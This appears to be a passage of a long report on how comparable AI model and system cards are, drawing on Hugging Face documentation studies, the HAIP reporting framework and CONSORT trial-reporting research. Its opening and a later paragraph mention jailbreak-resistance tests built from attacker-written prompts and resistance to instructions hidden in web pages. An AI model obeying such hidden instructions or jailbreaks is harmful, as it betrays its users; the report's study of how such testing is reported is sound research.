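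Giving two models the same questions in the same week still doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. OpenAI tested resistance to jailbreaks with a fixed set of prompts that attacking models had written specifically to defeat earlier GPT models. Astra refused more of them than its predecessors did, but OpenAI acknowledges that the older models were expected to score lower because the prompts targeted them. The fixed test therefore favoured Astra, though Astra may well be more robust, and it also did better against attackers that adapted to its answers.

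### One set of questions, 24 kinds of answer

The G7 has tried asking a much wider range of companies the same questions. Its Hiroshima AI Process began at a summit in Japan in May 2023 and launched a voluntary reporting framework in February 2025, which the OECD now runs. The framework's 39 questions, in seven sections, cover subjects such as how each participant identifies risks, secures its systems and labels AI-generated content. One stated aim was to make companies' safety measures easier to compare.

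*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, reviewed the first 24 submissions and found the answers hard to compare. Submissions ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one concentrated on its models. Eight answered mainly as developers of AI and six mainly as users of other companies' models, while the rest combined the two or took another approach.

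Much of this variety came from differences among the 24 participants. They ranged from firms with fewer than ten employees to multinationals, and included telecoms operators and consultants as well as companies that train large models. TELUS Digital marked several sections "not applicable" because it doesn't deploy advanced AI systems. The organisers had left the questions open and set no page limit so that different kinds of organisations could join. A form designed only for frontier developers would probably have produced more uniform answers, but from far fewer participants.

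The wording of the questions also caused problems. Many asked "Does your organization do X?", so companies could answer that they had a privacy policy without explaining how they kept personal details out of their training data. They described testing programmes but rarely gave error rates or scores, and most didn't clearly separate what they already did from what they planned to do. STREAM, by McCaslin and colleagues, had tried to avoid this weakness by asking for specific details.

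About a third of the submissions relied heavily on links to other documents. Some developers of large models pointed readers to their existing policies and system cards instead of writing full answers, even though they face the most public scrutiny and have plenty of staff to do so. Someone who turned to the framework because system cards are hard to compare could therefore still have to compare system cards. Links also make it difficult to track changes from year to year, because a company can rewrite the linked page.

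Bogen and colleagues still see value in the exercise, because answering the questions can help a company find gaps in its own procedures and work out who is responsible for what, even if outsiders can't use the result to rank it. They recommend combining open questions with structured ones, asking for more figures and showing companies examples of good answers.

Bogen and colleagues note that companies may resist measures that would expose where they lag behind their peers. Researchers at the University of Tokyo met with objections when they proposed ranking or scoring the submissions. But a company whose practices are unusually good loses out if nobody can see that.

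### How often developers report the same tests

Some tests are common across developers, and those for general ability are fairly widespread. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) includes two tables showing which tests developers reported for the same seven models, all since superseded. One table covers nine well-known capability tests, including tests of mathematics, science and programming. The other covers nine tests of safety and responsible behaviour, such as BBQ for bias, SimpleQA for factual accuracy and StrongREJECT for resistance to jailbreaks. The following totals count the ticks in each table.

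| Model | Capability tests reported, out of 9 | Safety and responsibility tests reported, out of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 8 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 | 8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 6 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3 | 0 |
| Mistral 3 Large | 3 | 1 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0 | 0 |
| All seven | 36 of 63 | 5 of 63 |

Developers reported more than half of the possible capability results, but only 8% of the possible results on safety and responsibility. For example, only OpenAI reported a StrongREJECT score, so it could not be compared with any other developer's.

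Stanford HAI points out that the companies run internal safety tests but rarely publish results on a shared set, so the empty cells don't show that they skipped testing. The figure of 8% also depends on which nine tests Stanford chose, and a different nine might have filled more cells. Those it dates come from 2021 to 2024, and a developer that had moved on to harder tests would get no credit for them. The virology test isn't on the list, although OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all reported some version of it in spring 2025.

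Some subjects are also harder to test in a standard way. A measure of fairness that suits a hiring tool may make no sense for a medical one. Refusing dangerous requests is a more similar task across systems, so the lack of common results there is harder to excuse.

A tick in the table shows only that a developer reported a test of that name. *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) describes 22 model and system cards collected for Free Systems' trading cards. Some developers reported dozens of numerical results and others only a handful, and two releases could each have long tables of scores but share few tests. When the same test did appear in both, the companies might have used different subsets of the questions, different tools, or different amounts of reasoning before each answer.

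In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) measured the problem on a much larger scale and built a public database of about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 tests. The name of a test can be ambiguous. For example, a claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on "MATH", a family of mathematics tests, refers to accuracy on the advanced part of a version called MATH-500. The database therefore records the exact version, part and scoring rule behind each figure.

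For 98.2% of the pairings of a model with a test, only one party had reported a result, so readers had nothing to check it against. Where several parties had reported, the amount of disagreement depends on how the team counted. Only 7.2% of those pairings showed a gap above the team's 5% threshold, but so did 94 (about 52%) of 181 narrower groups in which more than one organisation had reported on the same metric. Chance explains some of these gaps, because the threshold is the same for short and long tests. On a 100-question test, two properly conducted runs of the same model could easily differ by five points.

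Readers usually can't find out why two scores differ, because the settings are missing. Reuel and colleagues looked for basic settings, such as the maximum answer length and the "temperature", which controls how random the answers are, and found that at least one was missing for 96.5% of the results. In 180 pairings that both the developer and an outsider had reported, the outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of the basic settings and the developers' contained none. The database gathers much of its material automatically, so it may have missed some settings that developers published elsewhere, but most readers would miss them too.

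Campsie and colleagues observe that once the leading models all score near the maximum on a shared test, a slightly higher score is weak evidence that a model is better. This applies less to safety tests than to capability tests, because rare safety failures can matter a great deal. In the Astra card, the rate at which OpenAI's models resisted instructions hidden in web pages and other outside material rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. The gain is less than four points, but the failure rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, about one-eighteenth of its earlier level.

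Developers eventually have to replace tests that are no longer useful, and each replacement breaks the series of comparable scores. A company can keep its own scores comparable over time by running the same model on both the old test and the new one. OpenAI did this in September 2026, when it updated some of its alignment tests and added Astra's results on the new versions to the card. Comparing different companies' models would require all the developers to adopt the new test together, or an outside group to run it on every model, as SecureBio could do with the biology tests from its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026).

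## How developers fill in model card templates

Readers learn nothing from a shared heading if developers leave the section blank or fill it with text that would suit any model. The best evidence on what developers write under standard headings comes from Hugging Face, which recommends the same sections to everyone who uploads a model. Many uploaders are individuals or small teams, so their cards are a poor guide to how thoroughly OpenAI or Anthropic writes a system card. But they show which sections developers skip when they can, and what they write in the rest.

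### Which sections developers complete

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) analysed the model cards on Hugging Face as of October 1, 2022. Of the site's 74,970 models, 32,111 (about 43%) had a card, and these models accounted for 90.5% of downloads.

| Section | All cards that filled it in | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models that did |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
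| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Liang and colleagues found the sections by searching for keywords, so a card that mentioned CO2, for example, counted as having an environmental section even if it had little or nothing else on the subject.

Developers fill in the training section most often, probably because they already have the information. In 39.5% of the completed training sections, they listed settings such as the number of passes through the data, which they can copy from their code. Limitations take more thought, and an earlier Hugging Face study of its users found that section among the hardest to write. The share of new cards with a limitations section also fell by about 0.3 percentage points a week, after allowing for the type of model.

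Environmental sections were becoming more common, mainly because software was adding them. Of the 639 cards that had one, 542 appeared to come from AutoNLP or AutoTrain, two tools that build a model and write part of its card. The text in these sections matched the tools' template. Only 97 other cards, or 0.3% of all cards, had an environmental section.

The tools add a stock sentence to the card with an estimate of the emissions from training that particular model. This is more useful than an original paragraph of generalities, which is why Liang and colleagues welcomed the tools. Having software produce the answer while the developer does something else may also be an easy way to get a section filled in.

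### What the completed sections contain

Among the 100 most downloaded models, 89.2% of the completed limitations sections included a disclaimer, compared with 11.6% across all cards. Typically, the developer warned that the model was for demonstration only, or that anyone who built a product with it was responsible for reducing the risks. Such sentences protect the developer and could go into almost any card.

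About half of the limitations sections in popular models' cards also discussed problems with the data, and about half discussed problems with the model, both well above the rates for all cards. Some of these statements were specific. For example, one developer warned that a summarising model might ignore anything after the first 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words) of a document. Developers of popular models seem to have often included disclaimers in addition to real information rather than instead of it.

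Liang and colleagues found results in only 26.9% of completed evaluation sections, although the figure was 88.8% among the top 100 models. The low overall figure may be partly due to their method, because they removed tables before analysing the text, and developers often put their scores in tables.

Bhat and colleagues manually checked 132 documents from Hugging Face, GitHub and companies against 22 yes/no questions based on the 2019 template. Some of the documents were not labelled as model cards. For 18 of the 22 questions, fewer than half of the documents contained an answer. The exceptions were the model's type, its date or version, its intended uses and the kind of input it was built for. Only 32% named uses to avoid, and 35% discussed ethics. Fewer than 10% described how the developer had tried to reduce an ethical problem, and fewer than 10% gave any measurement of one.

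In the study, a "yes" means only that the document addressed the question, and many answers were vague. One developer described a model as "Dutch pre-trained BERT model" (BERT is a common type of language model). Readers could infer that the model took Dutch text as input, but not whether it would handle social media as well as news. Nvidia's card for PeopleNet, which finds people, bags and faces in images, answered the same question properly. It gave the image size and warned that the model might fail on objects smaller than 10 by 10 pixels, on objects more than 20% hidden, and in poor light.

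The name "Model Card" made little difference by itself. The documents on Hugging Face, which all carry the name, contained about as much information as GitHub documents that never mentioned model cards. Only one of the Hugging Face cards in the sample discussed ethics or bias. Companies and GitHub developers who had chosen the format did better, but this may be because careful developers are more likely to choose it.

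More recent cards have similar gaps. Mehraj, Cao and colleagues collected 90 cards in April 2025 for *AI Model Cards* (2025), covering popular models from Hugging Face, Kaggle, Nvidia and Google. They found that 34 cards described risks but only four described steps to reduce them, and that 22 mentioned possible bias but only five included steps to reduce it. In Google's collection, the seven Gemini cards gave less information than the three Gemma cards.

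Mehraj and colleagues also looked for the 2019 template's open section, "Caveats and Recommendations". Only two of the 90 cards had anything like it, one under that name and one under "Broader Implications". Bhat and colleagues' 22 questions did not cover this section, so their study can't show whether it was ever more common. Developers may have put some of the same concerns in a limitations section, which 38 of the 90 cards had. Still, an open section at the end of a template seems to do little to get developers to report risks the template doesn't list.

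### Whether better cards change what users do

Liang and colleagues also tested how adding a more detailed card affects a model's downloads. They picked 42 popular models that had no card, or one of 100 words or fewer. A team member who worked at Hugging Face wrote detailed cards for them, which took about 40 minutes each and averaged nearly 600 words. The team uploaded the cards in two batches in November 2022. They compared the models' downloads in the three weeks before and after with those of 92 similar models whose cards they had not changed.

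| Batch | Models given new cards | Change in their weekly downloads | Comparison models |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 26 | Up 2.2% | Up 2.4% |
| Second | 16 | Up 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%) | No significant change |

Liang and colleagues suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This isn't very convincing, because Thanksgiving fell on November 24 that year, within three weeks of both uploads, and the comparison models were subject to the same holiday. With so few models, the different results could easily be due to chance, and the larger batch showed no benefit.

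Even a reliable rise in downloads would not show that users understood the models better. A fuller card could attract people by making a model look well maintained, or by including instructions that make it easier to run, even if they never read about its limitations. A good limitations section could even reduce downloads by persuading people that the model was wrong for their purpose, which would be a failure by the study's measure even though those people had learned from the card.

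A better experiment would give people a card and ask them to choose a model or predict where it would fail. In *Interactive Model Cards* (2022), Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues came closer to this by asking people for their views on several card designs. The participants found a standard card too wordy to skim, and all of them doubted that an analyst without machine learning expertise would understand it or know how to act on it. Those doubts are opinions about other readers, though, not a test of what those readers understood.

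### Prompting developers as they write

Bhat and colleagues built DocML to help people write better model cards. It is an add-on for the notebooks in which data scientists write and run their code. It shows the template's headings beside the code, with an explanation of what belongs under each, and links parts of the card to the code they describe.

Sixteen people took part in the experiment, and half of them used the tool. Everyone learned about the model card proposal beforehand. Each participant received an unfinished notebook and a flawed card, and had two tasks of about 20 minutes each. The first was to choose a model and complete its card, and the second was to build a new model and update the card.

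Three of the eight people with the tool added something about ethics, and none of the eight without it did. Two of the three noted that the model used race and ethnicity, and the third also discussed how it might affect two particular groups. The people without the tool had also heard of model cards, so seeing the headings while working may matter more than knowing that a template exists.

The evidence for this is thin. If three of the 16 participants would have written about ethics with or without the tool, the chance that all three would be in the group with the tool is one in ten. One of the three also had a technical problem and got the tool only at the end of the second task.

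The tool did not make the cards more accurate. Bhat and colleagues planted three errors in the card that contradicted the notebook. The eight people with the tool corrected nine of a possible 24, and the eight without it corrected ten.

Five people with the tool also went beyond the template by adding sections of their own, such as a statement of the problem the model was meant to solve or an analysis of the data. But Bhat and colleagues observed that participants tended to add fewer new sections with the tool than without it, as critics of templates would expect. None of the added sections they describe was about a new kind of risk.

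### Safety text that depends on the developer

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers the 500 open-weight models most downloaded on Hugging Face in January 2026. Anyone can download and modify such models. All but two had a card, and 376 had fields specifically about safety, so blank cards are no longer the main problem among popular models.

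To see what the cards covered, Chae and colleagues counted words related to safety. The number depended much more on who had made the model than on its popularity, which explained less than 1% of the variation. Cards from Meta and Google contained many such words, while those for Alibaba's Qwen models contained few. When the team compared the cards' full text by computer, several developers' cards also formed distinct groups.

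If a developer uses the same safety text for all its models, readers learn little about any particular one. Some repetition is reasonable, because models from one family may share their training and weaknesses. But Chae and colleagues also found that safety sections often relied on broad warnings, such as that a model may generate harmful content, without explaining what the developer had tested or how the model had failed.

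The word counts may overstate how many model cards discuss these risks. The list for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers includes any word beginning with "capabilit", so a card that praised a model's "multilingual capabilities" would count. The list for information security includes "capabilities" and "availability". These were the two most common categories, with matches in 256 and 288 models respectively, and ordinary marketing language may account for many of the matches. Longer cards also have more chances to match, so some of the difference between developers may come from card length.

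The result on popularity appears to conflict with *AdaQE-CG* (Zhang, Sattari and colleagues, 2026), which measured the completeness of 123,013 Hugging Face cards and found that more popular models had more complete ones. Both results could be right, because Chae and colleagues counted only safety words and looked only at the top 500 models, where even the least popular has many users. Bhat and colleagues likewise found no significant difference between the most popular models on Hugging Face and moderately popular ones. Popular models may have more complete cards because fewer of them are abandoned projects, but greater popularity may not give serious developers a reason to write more about safety.

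### What a completeness score measures

Scoring is one way to compare thousands of cards. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) describes a system that scored 50 models for less than $3 in total. It searches the web for information on each item in a template. Three language models then rate what it finds as "detailed", "mentioned" or "absent", and the majority rating is used. Safety tests and critical risks together account for 45 of the 100 points.

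The 50 models lost the most points on deception (148 of a possible 200, or 74%), hallucinations (124, or 62%) and child safety (116, or 58%). Each of these items is worth four points per model.

These figures point to real gaps, but they are rough. Mamirov and colleagues report no check of the ratings against human judgement, and their text gives the number of items as 23 while their table of weights lists 36. A model can lose a point because the search missed a document. Some items may also not apply. The 50 include vision models, and the developer of a model that only labelled images would have little to report about deception, but the model would lose the same four points.

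Companies' total scores depend heavily on the template. In the Atlas, Mamirov and colleagues put xAI among the leaders, at about 80%, although it came joint last in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index. The index covers many things that carry little or no weight in the Atlas, such as labour and the use of computing power, so a company can do well on one and badly on the other without either being wrong.

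Most completeness scores have the same basic form:

score = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ

Here w is an item's share of the points, and c is the credit for the answer, from 0 for nothing to 1 for a full answer. A developer can make up for not answering one item by answering others. In the Atlas, a model with no information on deception, hallucinations or child safety would lose 12 points and could still score 88, more than the leading companies averaged. An unlisted risk has a weight of zero, so reporting it doesn't change the score.

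The credit is a problem too, because it depends on what the text looks like. Four invented entries on deception show how this might work:

| Entry in the card | Yes/no question | Three-level rating | What readers learn about the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | No | Absent | Nothing |
| "The model may sometimes mislead users." | Yes | Mentioned | Almost nothing |
| "We have not tested this model for deception." | Yes | Probably mentioned | That nobody should assume it passed a test |
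| Detailed results copied from a similar model's card | Yes | Detailed | Something that may be false |

The vague warning and the honest admission would probably get the same mark, and the copied results would get the highest. Mamirov and colleagues recognise that companies may write to raise their scores, but argue that their system calls for detail, that three raters are harder to fool than one, and that comparisons with other companies would expose selective disclosure. The first two should help against one-line answers, but having three language models rate the same text can't establish whether the developer ran the test.

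Software can now produce text of this kind in bulk. The tool that Zhang and colleagues built first looks for answers in a model's research paper and web page, then can fill any field still empty with an entry based on the cards of similar models. They say the text can be traced to its source. Borrowed text may be right about a design the models share, but it can't supply the results of a test that nobody ran on this model, and it would still raise the completeness score. Zhang and colleagues also cite *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025), a study of two million Hugging Face models, as evidence that documentation has declined as cards have become more templated and automatic.

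Automation can also make gaps easier to see. In *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026) had a language model sort the contents of 48 existing cards into the 2019 template and write "Not available" wherever a card had no information. It made few mistakes, and in the median card it lost 4.5% of the original facts. When they asked a language model to write new cards for the same models from papers and technical files, 26 of the 48 were entirely correct. The caveats section was among those that differed most from the developers' versions. It calls for judgement about what could go wrong, which the technical files may not contain.

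Chae and colleagues propose a safety template that would make some empty answers harder to give. Developers would describe how the model responded to particular kinds of misuse, how large the test was and who judged the answers. For several risks they could choose "not tested", and a separate field would list whatever they had not evaluated. Anyone who modified a model could refer to the original card but not copy it word for word. A scorer could then count reported results, admitted gaps and unanswered questions separately, so a disclaimer would no longer get the same credit as "not tested".

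## What reporting checklists did for clinical trials

Medical researchers have used CONSORT, a reporting checklist for randomised trials, since 1996, and McCaslin and colleagues took it as a precedent for STREAM. Its effects have been studied far more closely than system cards have. Trial reports have become more complete since CONSORT appeared. But hundreds of journals adopted it without making sure that authors followed it, and a report that looks complete can still leave out results the researchers had promised to report.

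### What CONSORT asks researchers to report

In a randomised trial, researchers assign patients to treatments by chance. The groups then start out alike, so any later difference probably comes from the treatment. The groups can end up unalike if a doctor finds out which treatment the next patient will get, because the doctor may hold back a frail patient until a gentler treatment comes up. Researchers prevent this with allocation concealment, for example by having a central computer reveal each assignment only after the patient has enrolled. Readers can't tell from the results alone whether the assignments were concealed.

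Many trial reports in the early 1990s left out such details. Two efforts in 1994 to fix the problem led to the first CONSORT statement in 1996. The statistician Douglas Altman wrote at the time that readers "should not have to infer what was probably done".

The current version, in *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025), has 30 items and a diagram that tracks how many patients entered the trial, dropped out and reached the final analysis. These six items show how the checklist works:

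| Item | What researchers must report | What could otherwise go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Where to find the trial's protocol and analysis plan | That the plan was different |
| 10 | Important changes after the trial began, including unplanned outcomes or analyses, with reasons | That they chose a result because it looked good |
| 15 | How they defined and assessed harms | That they found few side effects because they hardly asked |
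| 18 | How they concealed the next assignment | That doctors steered patients |
| 22 | How many patients they assigned, treated and analysed, and why they lost the rest | That patients left because the treatment made them ill |
| 27 | All harms or unintended events in each group | That the treatment does damage |

The checklist has grown from 22 items in 2001 to 25 in 2010 and 30 in 2025. The 2025 revision added items on data sharing, authors' conflicts of interest, how patients were involved in planning the trial, and how researchers looked for harms. More than a dozen extensions cover particular kinds of information or trial, such as acupuncture trials and trials that randomise whole villages or clinics.

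CONSORT sets the minimum content of a report and leaves the headings and order to the journal. Like STREAM, the checklist covers only reporting, and Hopewell and colleagues warn against using it to measure the quality of a trial.

A journal adopts CONSORT by endorsing it, which can mean very little. *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting* (Turner, Shamseer and colleagues, 2012) counted a journal as an endorser if it had published an editorial in support, recommended the checklist in its instructions to authors, or required authors to submit a completed copy. More than 600 journals had endorsed CONSORT by then, but few had published anything about whether their editors checked what authors sent in.

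### Fuller reports in endorsing journals

Turner and colleagues summarised a review for Cochrane, an organisation that compiles medical evidence. The review combined 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. Trials in journals that endorsed the checklist were reported more completely than trials in other journals on 25 of 27 measures, and five of the differences were statistically significant at the strict level the team had chosen. Trials in endorsing journals were 1.81 times as likely to describe allocation concealment adequately, and about 1.6 times as likely to explain how the researchers had chosen the number of patients or generated the random sequence.

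Those ratios apply to low baseline rates. If 20% of trials in other journals described concealment, for example, a ratio of 1.81 would mean that only 36% did in endorsing journals. Endorsement made no difference to how well researchers described the treatments, which they would probably have described anyway.

None of the evaluations randomly assigned journals to endorse CONSORT. Journals that endorse it may have more careful editors or attract more experienced researchers, and either would produce fuller reports without the checklist. Four of the five authors also led CONSORT or worked for it. They acknowledged the weaknesses in the evidence, and described endorsement as a weak intervention because journals weren't giving trial authors a clear message.

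Reports have also improved over the long run. *Are Reports of Randomized Controlled Trials Improving over Time?*, a review of 284 articles in leading journals, found a patient flow diagram in 6.5% of reports from 1995 and 84.4% of those from 2010. CONSORT very likely caused much of this increase, since its standard includes the diagram. The share of high-quality reports also rose, but by only three percentage points between 2005 and 2010.

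In *Large Language Model Analysis of Reporting Quality of Randomized Clinical Trial Articles*, Srinivasan, Berkowitz and colleagues (2025) used a language model to check 21,041 trial reports against the 2010 CONSORT checklist. Reports included on average 27% of the items in 1966 to 1990, 34% in the 1990s and 57% from 2010 onwards. After nearly three decades of CONSORT, the average report still omitted more than two in five items. Trial registries and better training may also have contributed to the rise.

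| Item | Reports that included it |
|---|---|
| Scientific background | 95.9% |
| Specific objectives | 89.2% |
| How the researchers concealed assignments | 16.1% |
| Where to find the protocol | 2.2% |

Researchers reliably supply what they would have written without a checklist, much as developers on Hugging Face fill in the training section and skip the limitations. The two low figures are slightly unfair because they include reports from before CONSORT existed. But even if every report that said where to find the protocol dated from 2010 or later, those reports would make up less than 5% of the total for that period.

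Srinivasan and colleagues dropped four items that the language model could not reliably assess. All four concern events that happen only in some trials, such as a change to the planned outcomes. When a report did not mention a change, the model tended to mark the item as unreported, though there may have been no change to report. A human reader with only the article would have the same difficulty. Requiring reports to state "we made no changes" when that is the case would solve this problem, just as requiring "not tested" would solve it in system cards.

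### Endorsing a checklist and enforcing it

Researchers have also run randomised trials of ways to get authors to follow CONSORT. Because the papers that get the extra help are chosen at random, the results are better evidence of cause than a comparison between journals.

Two of the trials tested ways to help authors while they wrote. Barnes, Boutron and colleagues (*Impact of an online writing aid tool*, 2015) gave 41 students the protocol of a real trial and four hours to write up its methods in six parts. For three randomly chosen parts, the students saw the relevant CONSORT item, a list of the details it calls for and an example of good reporting. For the other three, they had an empty box. Struthers, Harwood and colleagues (*There is no reliable evidence that providing authors with customized article templates*, 2025) tested a similar aid with working researchers. One group received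 a Word template with checklist items built in, and the comparison group received advice on which checklist to use.

The other three trials tested interventions made after authors had submitted a paper to a journal. In *Impact of a web-based tool (WebCONSORT) to improve the reporting*, Hopewell, Boutron and colleagues (2016) offered authors a checklist tailored to their type of trial when they revised their papers. In *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness*, Speich, Mann and colleagues (2023) emailed peer reviewers a list of ten important items to check for. In *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting*, Blanco, Schroter and colleagues (2020) had a CONSORT specialist at the journal *BMJ Open* read each paper, list exactly what was missing from eight core items, and ask the authors to add it in a request sent with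 the editor's decision.

| Trial | Help given | Papers assessed | Items reported with help | Without | Difference in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barnes and colleagues | Prompts and examples during writing | 41 | 71% | 50% | 21 (15 to 27) |
| Struthers and colleagues | Template during writing | 37 | 57% | 50% | 7 (−5 to 18) |
| Hopewell and colleagues | Tailored checklist at revision | 197 | 51% | 47% | 4 (−2 to 10) |
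| Speich and colleagues | Reminder to peer reviewers | 243 | 69% | 67% | 3 (−3 to 8) |
| Blanco and colleagues | Specialist's list of what was missing | 24 | 88% | 71% | 18 (4 to 32) |

The trials measured different sets of items, so the percentages in one row can't be compared with those in another. The percentages in the first and last rows were converted from scores out of 10 and out of 8, respectively. The difference in the last row is adjusted for how complete the papers were at the start. Only those two rows show a clear benefit.

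The students' result may not carry over to ordinary research. They wrote in a supervised session with nothing else to do, and the alternative was a blank box. When Struthers and colleagues sent templates to people writing in their own time, only 37 of 130 returned a manuscript, so the trial was too small to detect a modest benefit.

Designers of system card templates can learn more from the difference between the reminders and the specialist. Speich and colleagues gave reviewers the right list, but the reviewers could ignore it. In the *BMJ Open* trial, authors received requests about their own paper, such as to state exactly who did not know which treatment each patient was getting. The requests came with a letter from an editor who could still reject the paper, so the authors had good reason to answer them.

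That trial was small, with one journal and one specialist. The journal rejected six of the 24 papers after review, so Blanco and colleagues had to estimate those papers' final scores with a formula that counted rejecting a poorly reported trial as a success. The specialist spent an average of 87 minutes per paper on eight items, more time than most journals have committed. *BMJ Open* already required authors to submit a completed checklist, but its editors sometimes sent papers out for review without one.

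Tailored checklists create a new problem, because people can choose the wrong one. In the WebCONSORT trial, the team excluded 39% of the papers that journals had sent to the tool, mostly because they did not report randomised trials. Nearly a quarter of the remaining authors chose the wrong extension or missed the right one. A regulator that wrote separate templates for chatbots, coding agents and biology models could expect some developers to fill in the wrong one.

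### When a complete report is not a faithful one

A trial usually measures several outcomes, such as deaths, days in hospital and pain. Researchers name one or two in advance as primary, the ones on which the trial's conclusion depends, and list the others as secondary. They record the dated list in a public registry to stop anyone choosing the outcomes after seeing the results.

The list matters because chance alone will make some results look good. The trials discussed below planned an average of about 14 outcomes each. If a treatment did nothing and the outcomes were independent, a researcher who tested 14 of them would have about a 51% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁴) of finding at least one statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and could publish a paper reporting only that one.

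In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked for undisclosed changes to outcomes in every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. All five journals were on CONSORT's list of endorsers. The team compared the outcomes in each article with those in the pre-trial protocol or, if no such protocol was public, in the registry. They accepted disclosed changes because CONSORT allows them.

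The 67 trials had 97 primary outcomes. The articles reported 74 of these correctly, presented four as something other than primary and left out 19. They also left out 367 of the 818 planned secondary outcomes, and included 365 outcomes that the researchers had not planned and did not identify as new. Of the 67 trials, 58 had at least one discrepancy that called for a correction.

| Journal | Trials | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Secondary outcomes correctly reported | Undeclared new outcomes per trial | Correction letters published |
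|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 44% | 31% | 6.4 | 5 of 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 25% | 72% | 8.3 | 2 of 2 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 82% | 70% | 4.1 | 0 of 11 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 71% | 65% | 8.0 | 16 of 20 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 96% | 47% | 2.9 | 0 of 20 |

The *BMJ* and *Annals* figures rest on very few trials. Among the other three, the *New England Journal* had the best record on primary outcomes and the fewest outcomes added without disclosure, and it made protocols public most often, for 19 of its 22 trials. Yet it told the team that it had never required authors to comply with CONSORT, so a journal's listing as an endorser was evidently a poor guide to what its editors did.

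Anyone reading only the articles would have noticed almost none of this. An article can define its outcomes clearly, report a result for each and satisfy most of a checklist without mentioning that the original list of outcomes was different. Goldacre and colleagues found the changes by checking the registry, which took them one to seven hours per trial.

The team sent the journals a letter about each of the 58 trials with discrepancies, and the journals published 23 of the letters. *JAMA* and the *New England Journal* said they lacked space to report every planned outcome, although both had published articles that included unplanned ones. The *New England Journal* added that interested readers could compare the article with the registry and the protocol. *JAMA* considered registry errors mainly a matter for the people who run the registry. The *BMJ* formally corrected its report of one trial.

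Editors at *Annals* gave the fullest defence. They argued that planned outcomes can turn out to be poorly chosen, that registry entries are often vague or out of date, and that planning in advance is "not an altar at which to worship". They also told readers not to treat the project's assessments as an accurate measure of trial quality. The first argument is right, but it is a reason to declare a change, which is all that CONSORT requires. The second is partly right, because for one *Annals* trial the team found three different lists of outcomes in two registries and a protocol. But none of the five *Annals* trials had a public protocol from before the trial, so outsiders could check only the registry.

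Goldacre and colleagues took part in this dispute and also reported on it. They published their working for every trial, which let the journals and researchers look for mistakes, and they accepted two errors among 756 discrepancies. They did not try to show that researchers had switched outcomes to make a treatment look better. An earlier review they cite found eight studies of that question, in which switching favoured statistically significant results in about half of the trials.

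### Side effects that nobody expected

A drug in a trial can also cause harm that nobody thought to measure. One of the 22 items in the 2001 version of CONSORT covered harms. A 2004 extension added ten recommendations, such as defining each harmful event, explaining how the researchers collected reports of harm, and saying how many patients left the trial because of harm.

Researchers followed the recommendations inconsistently. *Reporting of harms data in RCTs* (Hodkinson, Kirkham and colleagues, 2013) reviewed seven studies covering almost 800 trials. In one study, 10% of trials of blood pressure treatments adequately described how researchers had collected information on harms. In another, 89% of drug trials from six prominent journals did. Definitions of harmful events were poor nearly everywhere. Some of these trials predated the extension, so the figures describe reporting in general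 more than compliance with the recommendations.

The revised extension, *CONSORT Harms 2022 statement, explanation, and elaboration* (Junqueira, Zorzela and colleagues, 2023), includes an item on unlisted risks. Researchers must describe whether and how they identified outcomes, including harms, that they had not specified in advance, and how they selected which of these to report. The main checklist used to cover "all important harms", which left researchers to decide what was important. Since 2025 it has covered all harms.

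Two reviews have applied the 2022 extension to particular treatments. In *Side-effects of mdma-assisted psychotherapy*, the median trial met half of the items, and none of the eight trials met more than 64%. The reviewers marked the item on unplanned outcomes "not applicable" for all eight. *Assessment of Harms Reporting Quality in Randomized Controlled Trials of Aesthetic Rhinoplasty* covers 58 trials of cosmetic nose surgery. All 58 explained why the researchers had run the trial, but only 11 stated objectives for harms as well as benefits. Most of the MDMA trials came out before 2022 and could not have followed the new list, but it mainly covers information that a careful researcher would have recorded anyway.

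The number of harms a trial finds depends heavily on how researchers ask about them. Bent, Padula and Avins tested this in *Better Ways to Question Patients about Adverse Medical Events* (2006) by randomly assigning 214 men with enlarged prostates, who had all taken a placebo for a month, to three groups. One group answered a simple open question about side effects, another answered an open question that explained what to include, and the third completed a checklist of 53 symptoms.

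| Method | Men who reported any problem | Problems reported |
|---|---|---|
| Simple open question | 14% | 11 |
| Open question with an explanation | 13% | 14 |
| Checklist of 53 symptoms | 77% | 238 |

Depending on the method, a researcher could truthfully write that about one man in seven had reported a problem or that three in four had. A reader comparing two drugs from separate trials could easily mistake a difference in the questions for a difference in safety. This is why CONSORT now has an item on how researchers assessed harms. Readers of AI reports faced the same difficulty when one virology test was used in two formats.

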